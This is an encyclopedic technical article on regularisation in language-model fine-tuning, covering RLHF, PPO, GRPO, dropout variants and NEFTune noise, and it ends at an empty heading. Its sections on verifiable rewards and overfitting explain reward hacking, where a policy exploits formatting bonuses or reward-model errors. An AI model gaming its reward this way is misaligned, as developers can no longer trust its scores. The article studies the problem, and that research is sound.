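# Regularisation in fine-tuning and overfitting to narrow reward signals

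## Fine-tuning, reward signals and what regularisation means

In machine learning, regularisation is any change to training that restricts or biases which solution the training finds, so that the solution works beyond the training signal. Most methods are simple, such as shrinking the weights, stopping early, adding noise or switching off parts of the network at random. Researchers developed them mainly for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and may do well on those examples but badly on new ones. Large language models also go through another kind of training, in which the model writes responses and a scoring procedure grades them. The score is only a stand-in for what the designers want, so a model that becomes very good at raising it may become worse at the intended task.

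### From pretraining to a learned reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage, pretraining, gives it broad knowledge but little tendency to follow instructions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, people write demonstrations, each a prompt with a good response, and the model learns to predict the response token by token.

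Demonstrations are expensive, and for many tasks people can judge a response more easily than write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on such judgments. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's output to human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. OpenAI then applied the method to general instructions in its InstructGPT models. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), this took about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 prompts with ranked responses and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

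The ranked responses train a reward model. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to human choices. It sets the probability that a rater prefers response y_w to response y_l at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

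Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the average negative log-probability of the choices that raters actually made:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Only differences between scores enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary.

### Updating the policy

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, π(y | x), a distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The policy samples a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the response more or less likely. The size and direction of the update depend on the advantage A, which measures how much better or worse the response scored than expected.

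Large updates can wreck a policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, therefore tracks how far each token's probability has moved since the policy last generated data:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

It then maximises the average of

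$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

With ε = 0.2, a value the paper suggests, the clipping range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. If a token has a positive advantage, the objective rises with its probability until the ratio reaches 1.2, then stays flat. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops improving once the ratio falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. They measured 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty.

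Clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, but does not bound the ratio itself. The ratio also compares the current policy with a recent version of it, so many small steps can still take the policy far from the starting model.

PPO needs a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses, and each response's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

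$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training still uses the clipped objective. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 responses per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 16. One stage of R1's training set ε to 10, so a token's probability could rise to eleven times its previous value before clipping removed the incentive to raise it further.

Most RLHF pipelines add a second restraint, the KL penalty, which is a cost proportional to how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, usually the supervised one. In its common form it changes the reward to

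$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm's average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ more. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including it: it discourages the policy from collapsing to a single kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. GRPO puts the same divergence directly into the loss. The coefficient β varies widely. It was 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's model trained by reinforcement learning alone. In the R1-Zero run, the developers also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. That penalty has the same formula as the original, but it is weak and no longer keeps the policy close to a fixed model.

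### Checkers, judges and a reward for formatting

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024) coined the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function. A correct response gets a fixed reward, and any other response gets none. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero on such rewards, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs.

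Where a rule is too rigid, developers can prompt another language model to act as judge. The judge receives the question, the scoring criteria and perhaps the right answer, and its verdict becomes the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, group reward models, rules and judges as proxy rewards, which are scores that training maximises but that only approximate what developers want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a different weakness in each: a reward model reduces many trade-offs to one number, a test suite checks only some of a program's requirements, and a judge's verdict depends on how it interprets the criteria.

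A small and very common case will serve as an illustration throughout. A program that checks mathematics has to find the final answer among pages of working, so developers ask the model to put it in a box or between tags, and they pay for doing so:

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{format}}.$$

DeepSeek-AI gave the two terms equal weight. Suppose each is worth 1 or 0, and the policy writes four responses to a hard question under GRPO. All four are wrong, but two use the box. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update reinforces only formatting. Now suppose all four use the box and two are right. The rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 1, but the advantages are the same, because each reward is 1 higher and subtracting the group's mean removes that difference. Using the box therefore earns as much credit in the first group as a right answer does in the second.

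With a strict format rule, the problem partly corrects itself, because the format term cancels out of the advantage once every response uses the box. The problem may persist with a judge that scores tidy layout as correctness, since layout can always become more elaborate.

### Three failures called overfitting

The literature uses "overfitting" for at least three things that can go wrong in these pipelines, and they call for different remedies.

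**The reward model fits its preference data too closely.** InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each response in a set of nine could appear in eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out comparisons.

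*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the problem with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. In its hypothetical dataset, options one and two are compared a thousand times, and options one and three only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option three wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss keeps falling however high the estimated score of option three rises. A policy trained on these scores picks option three and gets a true reward of 0. If each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed, enough data removes the error.

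**A policy may overfit its training prompts**, learning the solutions to those particular problems and doing worse on new ones. Its proxy reward is then higher on training prompts than on test prompts. This is the closest analogue of overfitting in supervised learning, though even there the gap can be misleading. InstructGPT's supervised models began to overfit on validation loss after one epoch (one pass through the demonstrations), but OpenAI trained them for 16 epochs because the extra passes improved both reward model scores and human ratings.

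**The policy exploits errors in the proxy reward.** Stiennon and colleagues also used the word "overfits" for this. As they optimised harder against an early reward model, summaries improved and then deteriorated, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Studying the effect requires a second measure, the gold reward, which comes from a stronger scorer that stands in for what is wanted and is not used to train the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model for this. Reward overoptimisation means that the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. "Reward hacking" is the apt term when the policy exploits an identifiable flaw, although a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), uses it for the whole phenomenon.

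In this third case the policy may generalise perfectly. Write Ĵ for the average proxy reward and J* for the average true reward on the same scale. The disappointment that awaits a developer who trusts the training score then splits in two:

$$\hat J_{\text{train}} - J^*_{\text{test}} = \big(\hat J_{\text{train}} - \hat J_{\text{test}}\big) + \big(\hat J_{\text{test}} - J^*_{\text{test}}\big).$$

The first bracket is the gap between training and test. The second is the proxy's error on the responses that the policy now produces. A policy that always puts a wrong answer in a correctly formatted box earns the formatting reward as reliably on new questions as on old ones, so the first bracket is zero and the second accounts for the whole shortfall. Shrinking the train-test gap cannot help this policy. A regulariser that only improved generalisation might make matters slightly worse by extending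 the trick to prompts where it had not yet worked.

One of these failures can lead to another. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, the policy goes wrong because the reward model is overfitted. But a policy can also exploit a hand-written rule, which has no training data to overfit.

A supervised model faces distribution shift when its test inputs come from somewhere other than its training data (they are out-of-distribution, or OOD), whereas under a learned reward the policy produces the shift itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the preference data come from one distribution of responses and the optimised policy defines another, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Mistakes that were rare among the original responses can become common because they score well. The reward model must therefore handle unfamiliar inputs, but the regulariser may well be applied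 to the policy. It could still help if it steered the policy towards responses that the reward model scores accurately, but that is a different property from generalising well and needs separate evidence.

### Dropout and other noise

Dropout is the best-known regulariser that works by randomness. At each training step it sets a random fraction p of a network's activations to zero and scales up the rest. For an activation h_i,

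$$\tilde h_i = \frac{m_i\, h_i}{1-p}, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p\\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p. \end{cases}$$

The m_i together form the mask. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the expected value equal to h_i, so the layers above receive signals of about the usual strength. The surviving activations double at p = 0.5 and grow tenfold at p = 0.9. Neither the mask nor the rescaling is used after training.

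Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, in a version that halved the weights at test time. They argued that a unit that cannot depend on other units has to learn something useful by itself. They also saw dropout as a computationally efficient way to average an enormous number of smaller networks that share weights. Fine-tuning was among the first uses. A pretrained network for reading handwritten digits made 118 errors on 10,000 test images after ordinary fine-tuning and 92 after fine-tuning with dropout. According to *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018), dropout in linear regression is equivalent to a penalty on squared weights, with a separate strength for each input that depends on the input's variance.

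InstructGPT's supervised stage used a dropout rate of 0.2. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) turned dropout off in all three stages of their pipeline because its random masks distort PPO's probability ratio.

Dropout belongs to a wider family, noise injection, which covers any random perturbation that developers add during training. The noise can enter at several points:

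- the inputs, as when Hinton and colleagues also deleted a random 20% of the pixels and brought errors in a network without pretraining down from about 130 to 110;
- the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside a language model;
- the activations, where dropout acts;
- the weights themselves;
- the labels, such as the record of which response a rater preferred;
- the reward.

Noise in the reward is often unintentional. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a checker that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones, each at a fixed rate. They correct for these errors instead of using them to regularise. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Right answers still earn more, though by a smaller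 margin than with a perfect checker. A checker that always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer could also accept 10% of wrong answers at the start of training, but the policy would learn to produce that kind.

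## Dropping most features while fine-tuning image classifiers

The clearest evidence that dropout during fine-tuning helps under distribution shift comes from image classification. In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) took networks pretrained on 1.2 million labelled images and fine-tuned them on much smaller datasets, setting 90% of the features in the last hidden layer to zero at every training step. The resulting classifiers were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image than ordinary fine-tuned ones, and also beat combinations of several models, which Zhang and Bottou regarded as the strongest alternative. A 90% dropout rate is unusually high; Hinton and colleagues, for instance, dropped half of the hidden units when they fine-tuned their digit classifiers.

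### Three distributions and redundant features

Zhang and Bottou work with three data distributions, whereas textbook learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same one. A network learns its features from a large pretraining dataset, adapts to the task of interest on a smaller one, and is then tested on data with the same labels but from another source. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general image classifier on photographs and paintings of dogs and elephants, then test it on sketches of them.

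A feature here is one of the numbers that the last hidden layer passes to the final linear layer, which weights them to produce a score for each class. A feature is strongly relevant if it lowers the training error even when all the other features are available. It is weakly relevant if it helps only alongside some subsets of the others. Suppose that skin texture and the outline of the trunk each identify every elephant in the training images. Either one alone brings the error to zero, so neither improves on the other and both are only weakly relevant. A classifier that learned only texture will fail on sketches, which show no skin texture, but one that learned both features can still use the trunk's outline.

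Gradient descent tends to produce a classifier that relies on one feature, through an effect called gradient starvation. With a linear prediction ŷ = Σ wᵢxᵢ and squared loss (y − ŷ)², the gradient for each weight is proportional to (y − ŷ)xᵢ, so once any feature has brought the error close to zero, all the weights stop changing. Suppose two features are always present, with values 1 and 0.1, and the target is 1. Starting from zero, the weights grow in proportion to the features' values, and the larger feature eventually supplies 99% of the prediction. The smaller feature is just as reliable, but if the larger one is missing at test time, the prediction drops to 0.01.

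### The linear case

With dropout, the final layer can no longer count on any single feature. The prediction becomes

$$\hat y_m = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{1-p}\, w_i x_i .$$

The factor mᵢ/(1 − p) has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1/(1 − p), which leaves a variance of p/(1 − p). The masks are independent, so the variances of the separate terms add up, and the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(y-\hat y_m)^2 = \Big(y-\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2 .$$

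The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises the square of each feature's contribution. The penalty's multiplier is 1 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9.

Now take ten identical features, all equal to the target, which is 1. Without dropout, any weights that sum to 1 give zero loss, so the loss provides no reason to use more than one feature. With p = 0.9, a solution that puts weight w on a single feature costs (1 − w)² + 9w². The best choice is w = 0.1, and the cost is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9. Spreading a total weight s equally over all ten costs

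$$(1-s)^2 + 9\cdot 10\cdot\Big(\frac{s}{10}\Big)^2 = (1-s)^2 + 0.9\,s^2 ,$$

which is lowest at s ≈ 0.53, where it comes to about 0.47. Training with dropout therefore favours the spread-out solution by a wide margin.

If five of the ten features are zero in the test data, the single-feature solution has an even chance of predicting zero, while the other solution always keeps half of its score. In a regression problem, 0.53 would be a poor estimate of 1, but a classifier only compares scores between classes, so shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change which class scores highest.

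When all features have the same scale, this penalty is an ordinary L2 penalty, which penalises the sum of squared weights. Zhang and Bottou treat dropout, L2 regularisation and training on random subsets of features as equivalent ways of encouraging a linear model to use more features. However, the dropout and L2 penalties differ when the features have different scales. In the example with features of 1 and 0.1, let c₁ and c₂ be their contributions to the prediction. Dropout penalises c₁² + c₂², which for a given total contribution is smallest when c₁ and c₂ are equal. An L2 penalty on the weights is c₁² + 100c₂², because the small feature needs a weight ten times as large to contribute as much, and this penalty preserves the 99-to-1 split. In deep networks the equivalence does not hold at all, because an L2 penalty on the inner layers encourages sparse representations, which contain fewer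 features.

### Ninety per cent dropout on four datasets

Zhang and Bottou applied the mask only to the last hidden layer. They used residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to a running total:

$$\Phi(x) = x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x+f_1(x)\big) + \dots$$

The final layer takes as input Φ(x), the sum of every block's contributions. Features from early blocks can therefore reach it directly, and a mask on Φ(x) applies to all the blocks' contributions at once. The two networks were ResNet50, a convolutional network with 25 million parameters, and ViT-L-16, a vision transformer with 304 million.

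Each of the four datasets contains between about 10,000 and 25,000 images, divided into four domains that share the same labels. PACS, for example, includes photographs and sketches. The experimenters fine-tuned on three domains, tested on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four choices of test domain. They tried six combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and chose among them by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. Choosing this way makes the results more credible, because tuning a method on the shifted data can by itself make the method look robust to distribution shift.

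ResNet50 averaged 72.0% on the unseen domains after ordinary fine-tuning and 74.0% after fine-tuning with 90% dropout. Averaging the outputs of checkpoints from a single run (an ensemble) gave 72.9%, as did averaging their weights. Combining the final models from separate runs scored slightly lower. Dropout helped the vision transformer less, raising its average from 70.5% to 71.4%, with no gain on the Office Home dataset. No averaging method took the transformer above 70.6%.

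The accuracy of ResNet50 changes smoothly with the dropout rate:

| Dropout rate | VLCS | Office Home | PACS | Terra Incognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.3 | 71.4 | 87.3 | 51.0 | 72.0 |
| 50% | 79.7 | 73.1 | 88.0 | 52.4 | 73.3 |
| 90% | 80.1 | 73.6 | 88.5 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
| 95% | 80.4 | 73.0 | 88.4 | 52.3 | 73.5 |

A conventional dropout rate of 50% gives about two thirds of the gain. A much higher rate adds the rest, but average performance begins to fall past 90%.

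The two-point improvement from dropout is modest, cutting the error rate from 28% to 26%, but consistent. On all four datasets, the lower quartile of the dropout runs beat the upper quartile of every alternative, so the gain does not depend on a lucky choice of learning rate. The benefits of ensembles and dropout seem to overlap, since a single-run ensemble adds 0.9 points to ordinary fine-tuning but only 0.6 to fine-tuning with dropout. The experiments do not test a strong L2 penalty on the final layer alone, which would be a natural comparison given the linear theory.

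### Distorted features and missing features

Gradient starvation is one explanation for why fine-tuned classifiers do badly on new distributions. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed another in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, that fine-tuning damages good features instead of neglecting them. A new task usually needs a new final layer, which starts with random weights. The early gradients pass through these weights and change the pretrained features to suit them. The changes fit the fine-tuning images, but features that matter mainly for other images do not change to match, so the finished classifier misinterprets those features.

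If distortion of the pretrained features is the main problem, letting the final layer learn faster than the rest should help, because the pretrained features then need to adjust less. Zhang and Bottou tried a learning rate ten times higher in the final layer. Without dropout, this raised the ResNet50 average from 72.0% to 72.7%. With dropout, it made little difference (74.25% against 74.03%). Dropout still added about 1.5 points when the final layer learned faster, so most of its benefit probably doesn't come from reducing distortion.

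The gain from heavy dropout may come from features that the pretrained network already contains. Zhang and Bottou argue that fine-tuning on a small dataset is close to a linear process, which can reweight existing features but hardly creates new ones. Two of their experiments support this. When they trained ResNet50 from random weights on VLCS, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% lowered accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar domains. They also compared two ResNet50 networks pretrained on the same images. The one used in the main experiments was pretrained with many random distortions of the images, such as erasing patches and pasting pieces of one image into another. The other had a simpler pretraining recipe, and its gain from 90% dropout was smaller, at 0.6 points (from 70.0% to 70.6%). Even with dropout, it was less accurate than the first network without dropout.

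Theory and a more recent experiment support this. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, analysed a two-layer linear network and showed that a feature with zero strength at the start of fine-tuning stays at zero. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The training text consisted of geometric statements about cities, and the models' final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines, with examples that never mixed cities from the Americas with cities elsewhere. The models' best accuracy on mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Models that never generalised fitted the familiar examples just as well as those that did,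 so accuracy on familiar examples did not predict accuracy on mixed ones.

Yang and Park also tried a regulariser that slows changes to the model's internal representation during fine-tuning. Models that had a good map of the cities could still learn the task, while those with a poor map largely failed even on familiar examples. In these experiments, regularising fine-tuning helped models that already had the right features but could not create features that were missing.

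### Regularised dropout in language models

Zhang and Bottou expect very large dropout to have even more room to help in large foundation models, because pretraining gives those models richer features, but they did not test any. Their classifiers also have fewer than a hundred labels, whereas a language model predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and it is unclear whether its predictions would stay accurate with a 90% mask on the last layer.

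Work on language models began with lower rates and more elaborate schemes. R-Drop, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, introduced, passes each training example through the network twice with different dropout masks. The two masks produce two output distributions, P₁ and P₂, and the loss adds a term for their disagreement:

$$-\log P_1(y\mid x) - \log P_2(y\mid x) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_2)+\mathrm{KL}(P_2\|P_1)\Big].$$

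R-Drop's KL term compares the model with itself, so unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, it doesn't pull the model towards its starting point. On GLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, R-Drop raised the average score of BERT-base, an early pretrained language model, from 82.85 to 84.06, and that of the larger RoBERTa-large from 88.93 to 89.73. The test examples were much like the training data.

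Bi-Drop (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses dropout masks to decide which weights to update. It computes a gradient under each of several masks and favours weights whose gradients are large and agree across the masks. To test it under distribution shift, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on 5,000 examples from SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and evaluated it on three other datasets for the same task. Average accuracy on those three was 61.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, 61.6% with R-Drop and 63.2% with Bi-Drop. On SNLI itself, the three methods were within 0.3 points of each other. When the training data came from MNLI, a more varied dataset, Bi-Drop's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning halved to about one point.

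The random final layer that is central to Kumar and colleagues' account is common in classifiers like these, but less common in current language models, which usually keep their pretrained output layer when developers fine-tune them to write text. Reward models are an important exception because they receive a new output layer. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports that later studies that phrased classification tasks as text patterns, without a new final layer, found strong generalisation to new distributions, and that their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

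### Dropout on low-rank updates

Most fine-tuning of large models outside the big laboratories now uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x. Standard implementations offer ordinary dropout on the learned path. *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that masks the learned matrices themselves. It drops columns of A and rows of B at rate p, so each entry of BA is zero with probability 2p − p², or 75% at p = 0.5. Training averages the loss over several masks, and the finished model averages its outputs over several masks.

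Lin and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on general instructions and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The original model scored 40.8%, plain LoRA 40.6% and LoRA Dropout 42.5%. Plain fine-tuning had slightly harmed a skill that the data did not cover, while fine-tuning with dropout improved it. Some of the improvement may come from averaging several models at test time, since removing that step lowered scores in their tests on smaller tasks. Accuracy also rose and then fell as the dropout rate increased. *FedLoDrop* (2025) also attributes this pattern to overfitting when there is too little dropout and to the small update having too few parameters to learn the task when there is too much.

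Other results are less encouraging. Huang and Balestriero (2024), in *ALLoRA*, point out that the penalty derived above is an average over all possible masks, while a fine-tuning run samples only some of them. The gap between the sampled loss and its average shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so in a short run dropout adds mostly noise rather than regularisation. In LoRA, the matrix B also starts at zero, and dropout restrains its growth much more than that of A, which slows early learning.

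Their experiments fit this analysis. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B to infer occupations from short biographies, high dropout rates gave the worst accuracy after a few passes through the data but the best after ten. They also ran their own variant of LoRA on three LLaMA models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with and without 5% dropout. The averages over eight commonsense tests differed by at most 0.4 points, with neither setting consistently ahead. These runs didn't test high rates, but they suggest that the small default rates in common use make almost no difference to accuracy.

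More recent studies report that moderate dropout rates work, though each study uses a different measure. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) found that 10% dropout on the attention weights was clearly the best setting when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to update its knowledge. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) recommends a moderate rate for LoRA because it kept a small Llama model useful while limiting how much training text an attacker could extract.

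In pretraining, by contrast, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) found that models did better without dropout when they saw their data only once, since there is little overfitting to prevent. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) accepts that finding for dropout on activations, but recommends skipping whole layers at random, mainly because this saves up to 25% of the training computation.

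### A large gain in a looped model

The largest recent gain comes from an unusual architecture, the looped language model, which sends its input through the same block of layers several times, so a single LoRA update acts at every pass. In *Loop Dropout*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning makes this update useful mainly in the last pass. Their method switches the whole update off in randomly chosen passes, with probability 0.5, and doubles it in the others. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on problems modelled on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. Accuracy rose from 85.3% to 86.5% on GSM8K and from 38.9% to 47.5% on MATH-500, which contains competition problems. LoRA Dropout reached 42.1% on MATH-500 and took about four times as long to train as plain LoRA.

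As with Bi-Drop, the gain is much larger on the harder, less familiar test, but its size depends on tuning. When every method used the same learning rate, the improvement on MATH-500 was 3.9 points instead of 8.7. On general instruction tuning, the average over six benchmarks rose by only half a point.

In the linear derivation above, only the variance of the mask matters, so any other noise with the same mean and variance would produce the same penalty. In a control experiment, Zhu, Xu and colleagues replaced the on-off masks with matching continuous noise. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 44.0% with the masks, 40.1% with plain LoRA and 37.9% with the continuous noise. Masks without rescaling did not help either, at 39.3%. The benefit in this model seems to come from forcing the update to work when some of its applications are entirely absent, which is closer to the original idea of finding weakly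 relevant features than to a penalty on squared weights.

### Correct labels and flawed rewards

The models in these experiments all learned from labels or demonstrations that the experimenters treated as correct, rather than by maximising a reward. The difficulty was generalising to new inputs. Redundant features help with this because they all predict the right answer, and some of them still predict it after the inputs shift.

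A flawed reward changes what the features are trained to predict. A judge that gives higher scores to boxed answers, right or wrong, will reward the box whichever internal features lead the policy to write it. If dropout works on the policy as it does on a classifier, it will make this habit depend on many features instead of a few. This is consistent with the derivation, where replacing the correct label y with the judge's score changes the target but not the penalty, so the weight spreads over whatever predicts the score. Dropout inside a reward model is a separate case because it could change the score itself.

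A further result from Feng and colleagues suggests that dropout might also make such a habit harder to remove. They trained models with 135 million parameters on one specialised kind of text, such as writing about music, and then fine-tuned them on another, such as chemistry. Adding dropout during the first stage helped the models retain the first subject through the second, which is an advantage when the skill is useful. The researchers measured retention as prediction loss and did not study reinforcement learning, so the effect may not hold for a trick learned from a flawed reward.

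## Adding noise to word embeddings during instruction tuning

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested a much gentler kind of noise than 90% dropout in instruction tuning, the supervised stage in which a language model learns to answer requests. The method added small random numbers to the embeddings of the training text and changed nothing else. On one dataset, this more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a common test of answer quality. However, another language model judges the answers in this test, and models trained with noise write longer answers, which such judges tend to rate higher.

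### The noise and its size

At each training step, the model's first layer turns the L tokens of an example into L vectors of d numbers each. NEFTune then works as follows:

1. Draw a random number ε between −1 and 1, with equal probability everywhere in that range, for every entry of every vector.
2. Multiply all of these numbers by α/√(Ld), where α is a setting that the developer chooses.
3. Add the result to the embeddings.
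4. Compute the loss on the original target tokens and update the weights as usual.

In symbols, the noisy embeddings are

$$X' = X + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim \text{Uniform}(-1,1).$$

The finished model runs without noise.

Each ε has a mean square of 1/3, so the squared length of the whole noise vector averages α²/3, and its typical length, or norm, is α/√3. For a sequence of 100 tokens in a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, √(Ld) is 640, so with α = 5 no entry changes by more than 5/640, or about 0.008. The norm for the whole sequence is about 2.9. This total stays the same for longer sequences, so each token receives less noise. The norm per token is about 0.29 at 100 tokens and 0.14 at 400.

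The noise is too small to turn one token into another. Jain and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of 5,200 training examples, then replaced each noisy embedding with the nearest real token. No token changed at any α up to 15, the highest value in their main experiments.

Later papers use the same name for different amounts of noise. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (Christophe, Raha and colleagues, 2024) prints the scale as √(α/(Ld)), which at α = 5 gives less than half the original noise. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) describes a fixed magnitude of 0.1. If 0.1 is the limit for each entry, it is about thirteen times the original value in the example above.

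The average effect of small noise on the loss ℓ follows from a second-order expansion. The first-order terms cancel because positive and negative noise are equally likely, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(X') \approx \ell(X) + \frac{\alpha^2}{6Ld}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial X_{ij}^2}.$$

The extra term is large where the loss curves sharply around a training example, so training favours predictions that barely change when the embeddings change slightly. In a linear model with squared loss, the term becomes an ordinary L2 penalty on the weights. This penalty does not balance the contributions of large and small features as dropout does, so at least in the linear case, additive noise lacks the property that probably made dropout useful for image classifiers. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot conclusively explain why NEFTune works.

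### The gains on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval consists of 805 prompts. A judge, usually GPT-4, compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Jain and colleagues tuned LLaMA-2-7B on four instruction datasets, with these results:

| Training data | Win rate without noise | Win rate with noise | Characters per training answer | Characters per answer without noise | Characters per answer with noise |
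|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79% | 64.69% | 270 | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.34% | 79.60% | 1,356 | 864 | 1,404 |
| ShareGPT | 68.74% | 76.28% | 1,277 | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00% | 70.61% | 649 | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The well-known 35-point gain came only from tuning on the Alpaca dataset. Gains on the other datasets were between 7.5 and 9.3 points, although a 70-billion-parameter model tuned on Evol-Instruct gained nearly 14.

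Noise also helped a model that had already been through RLHF. LLaMA-2-Chat scored 71.4% as Meta released it, 74.4% after further tuning on Evol-Instruct, and 81.7% when that tuning included noise. Jain and colleagues caution that the extra tuning may have made the model worse at avoiding toxic output, but they did not test this rigorously.

For each dataset, they tried three noise levels and reported the one that scored highest on AlpacaEval with ChatGPT as judge. Choosing the noise level on the test favours the method, but probably only slightly here, because all three levels scored between 61.2% and 62.6% on Alpaca with that judge, against 48.3% without noise.

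### Less copying from the training answers

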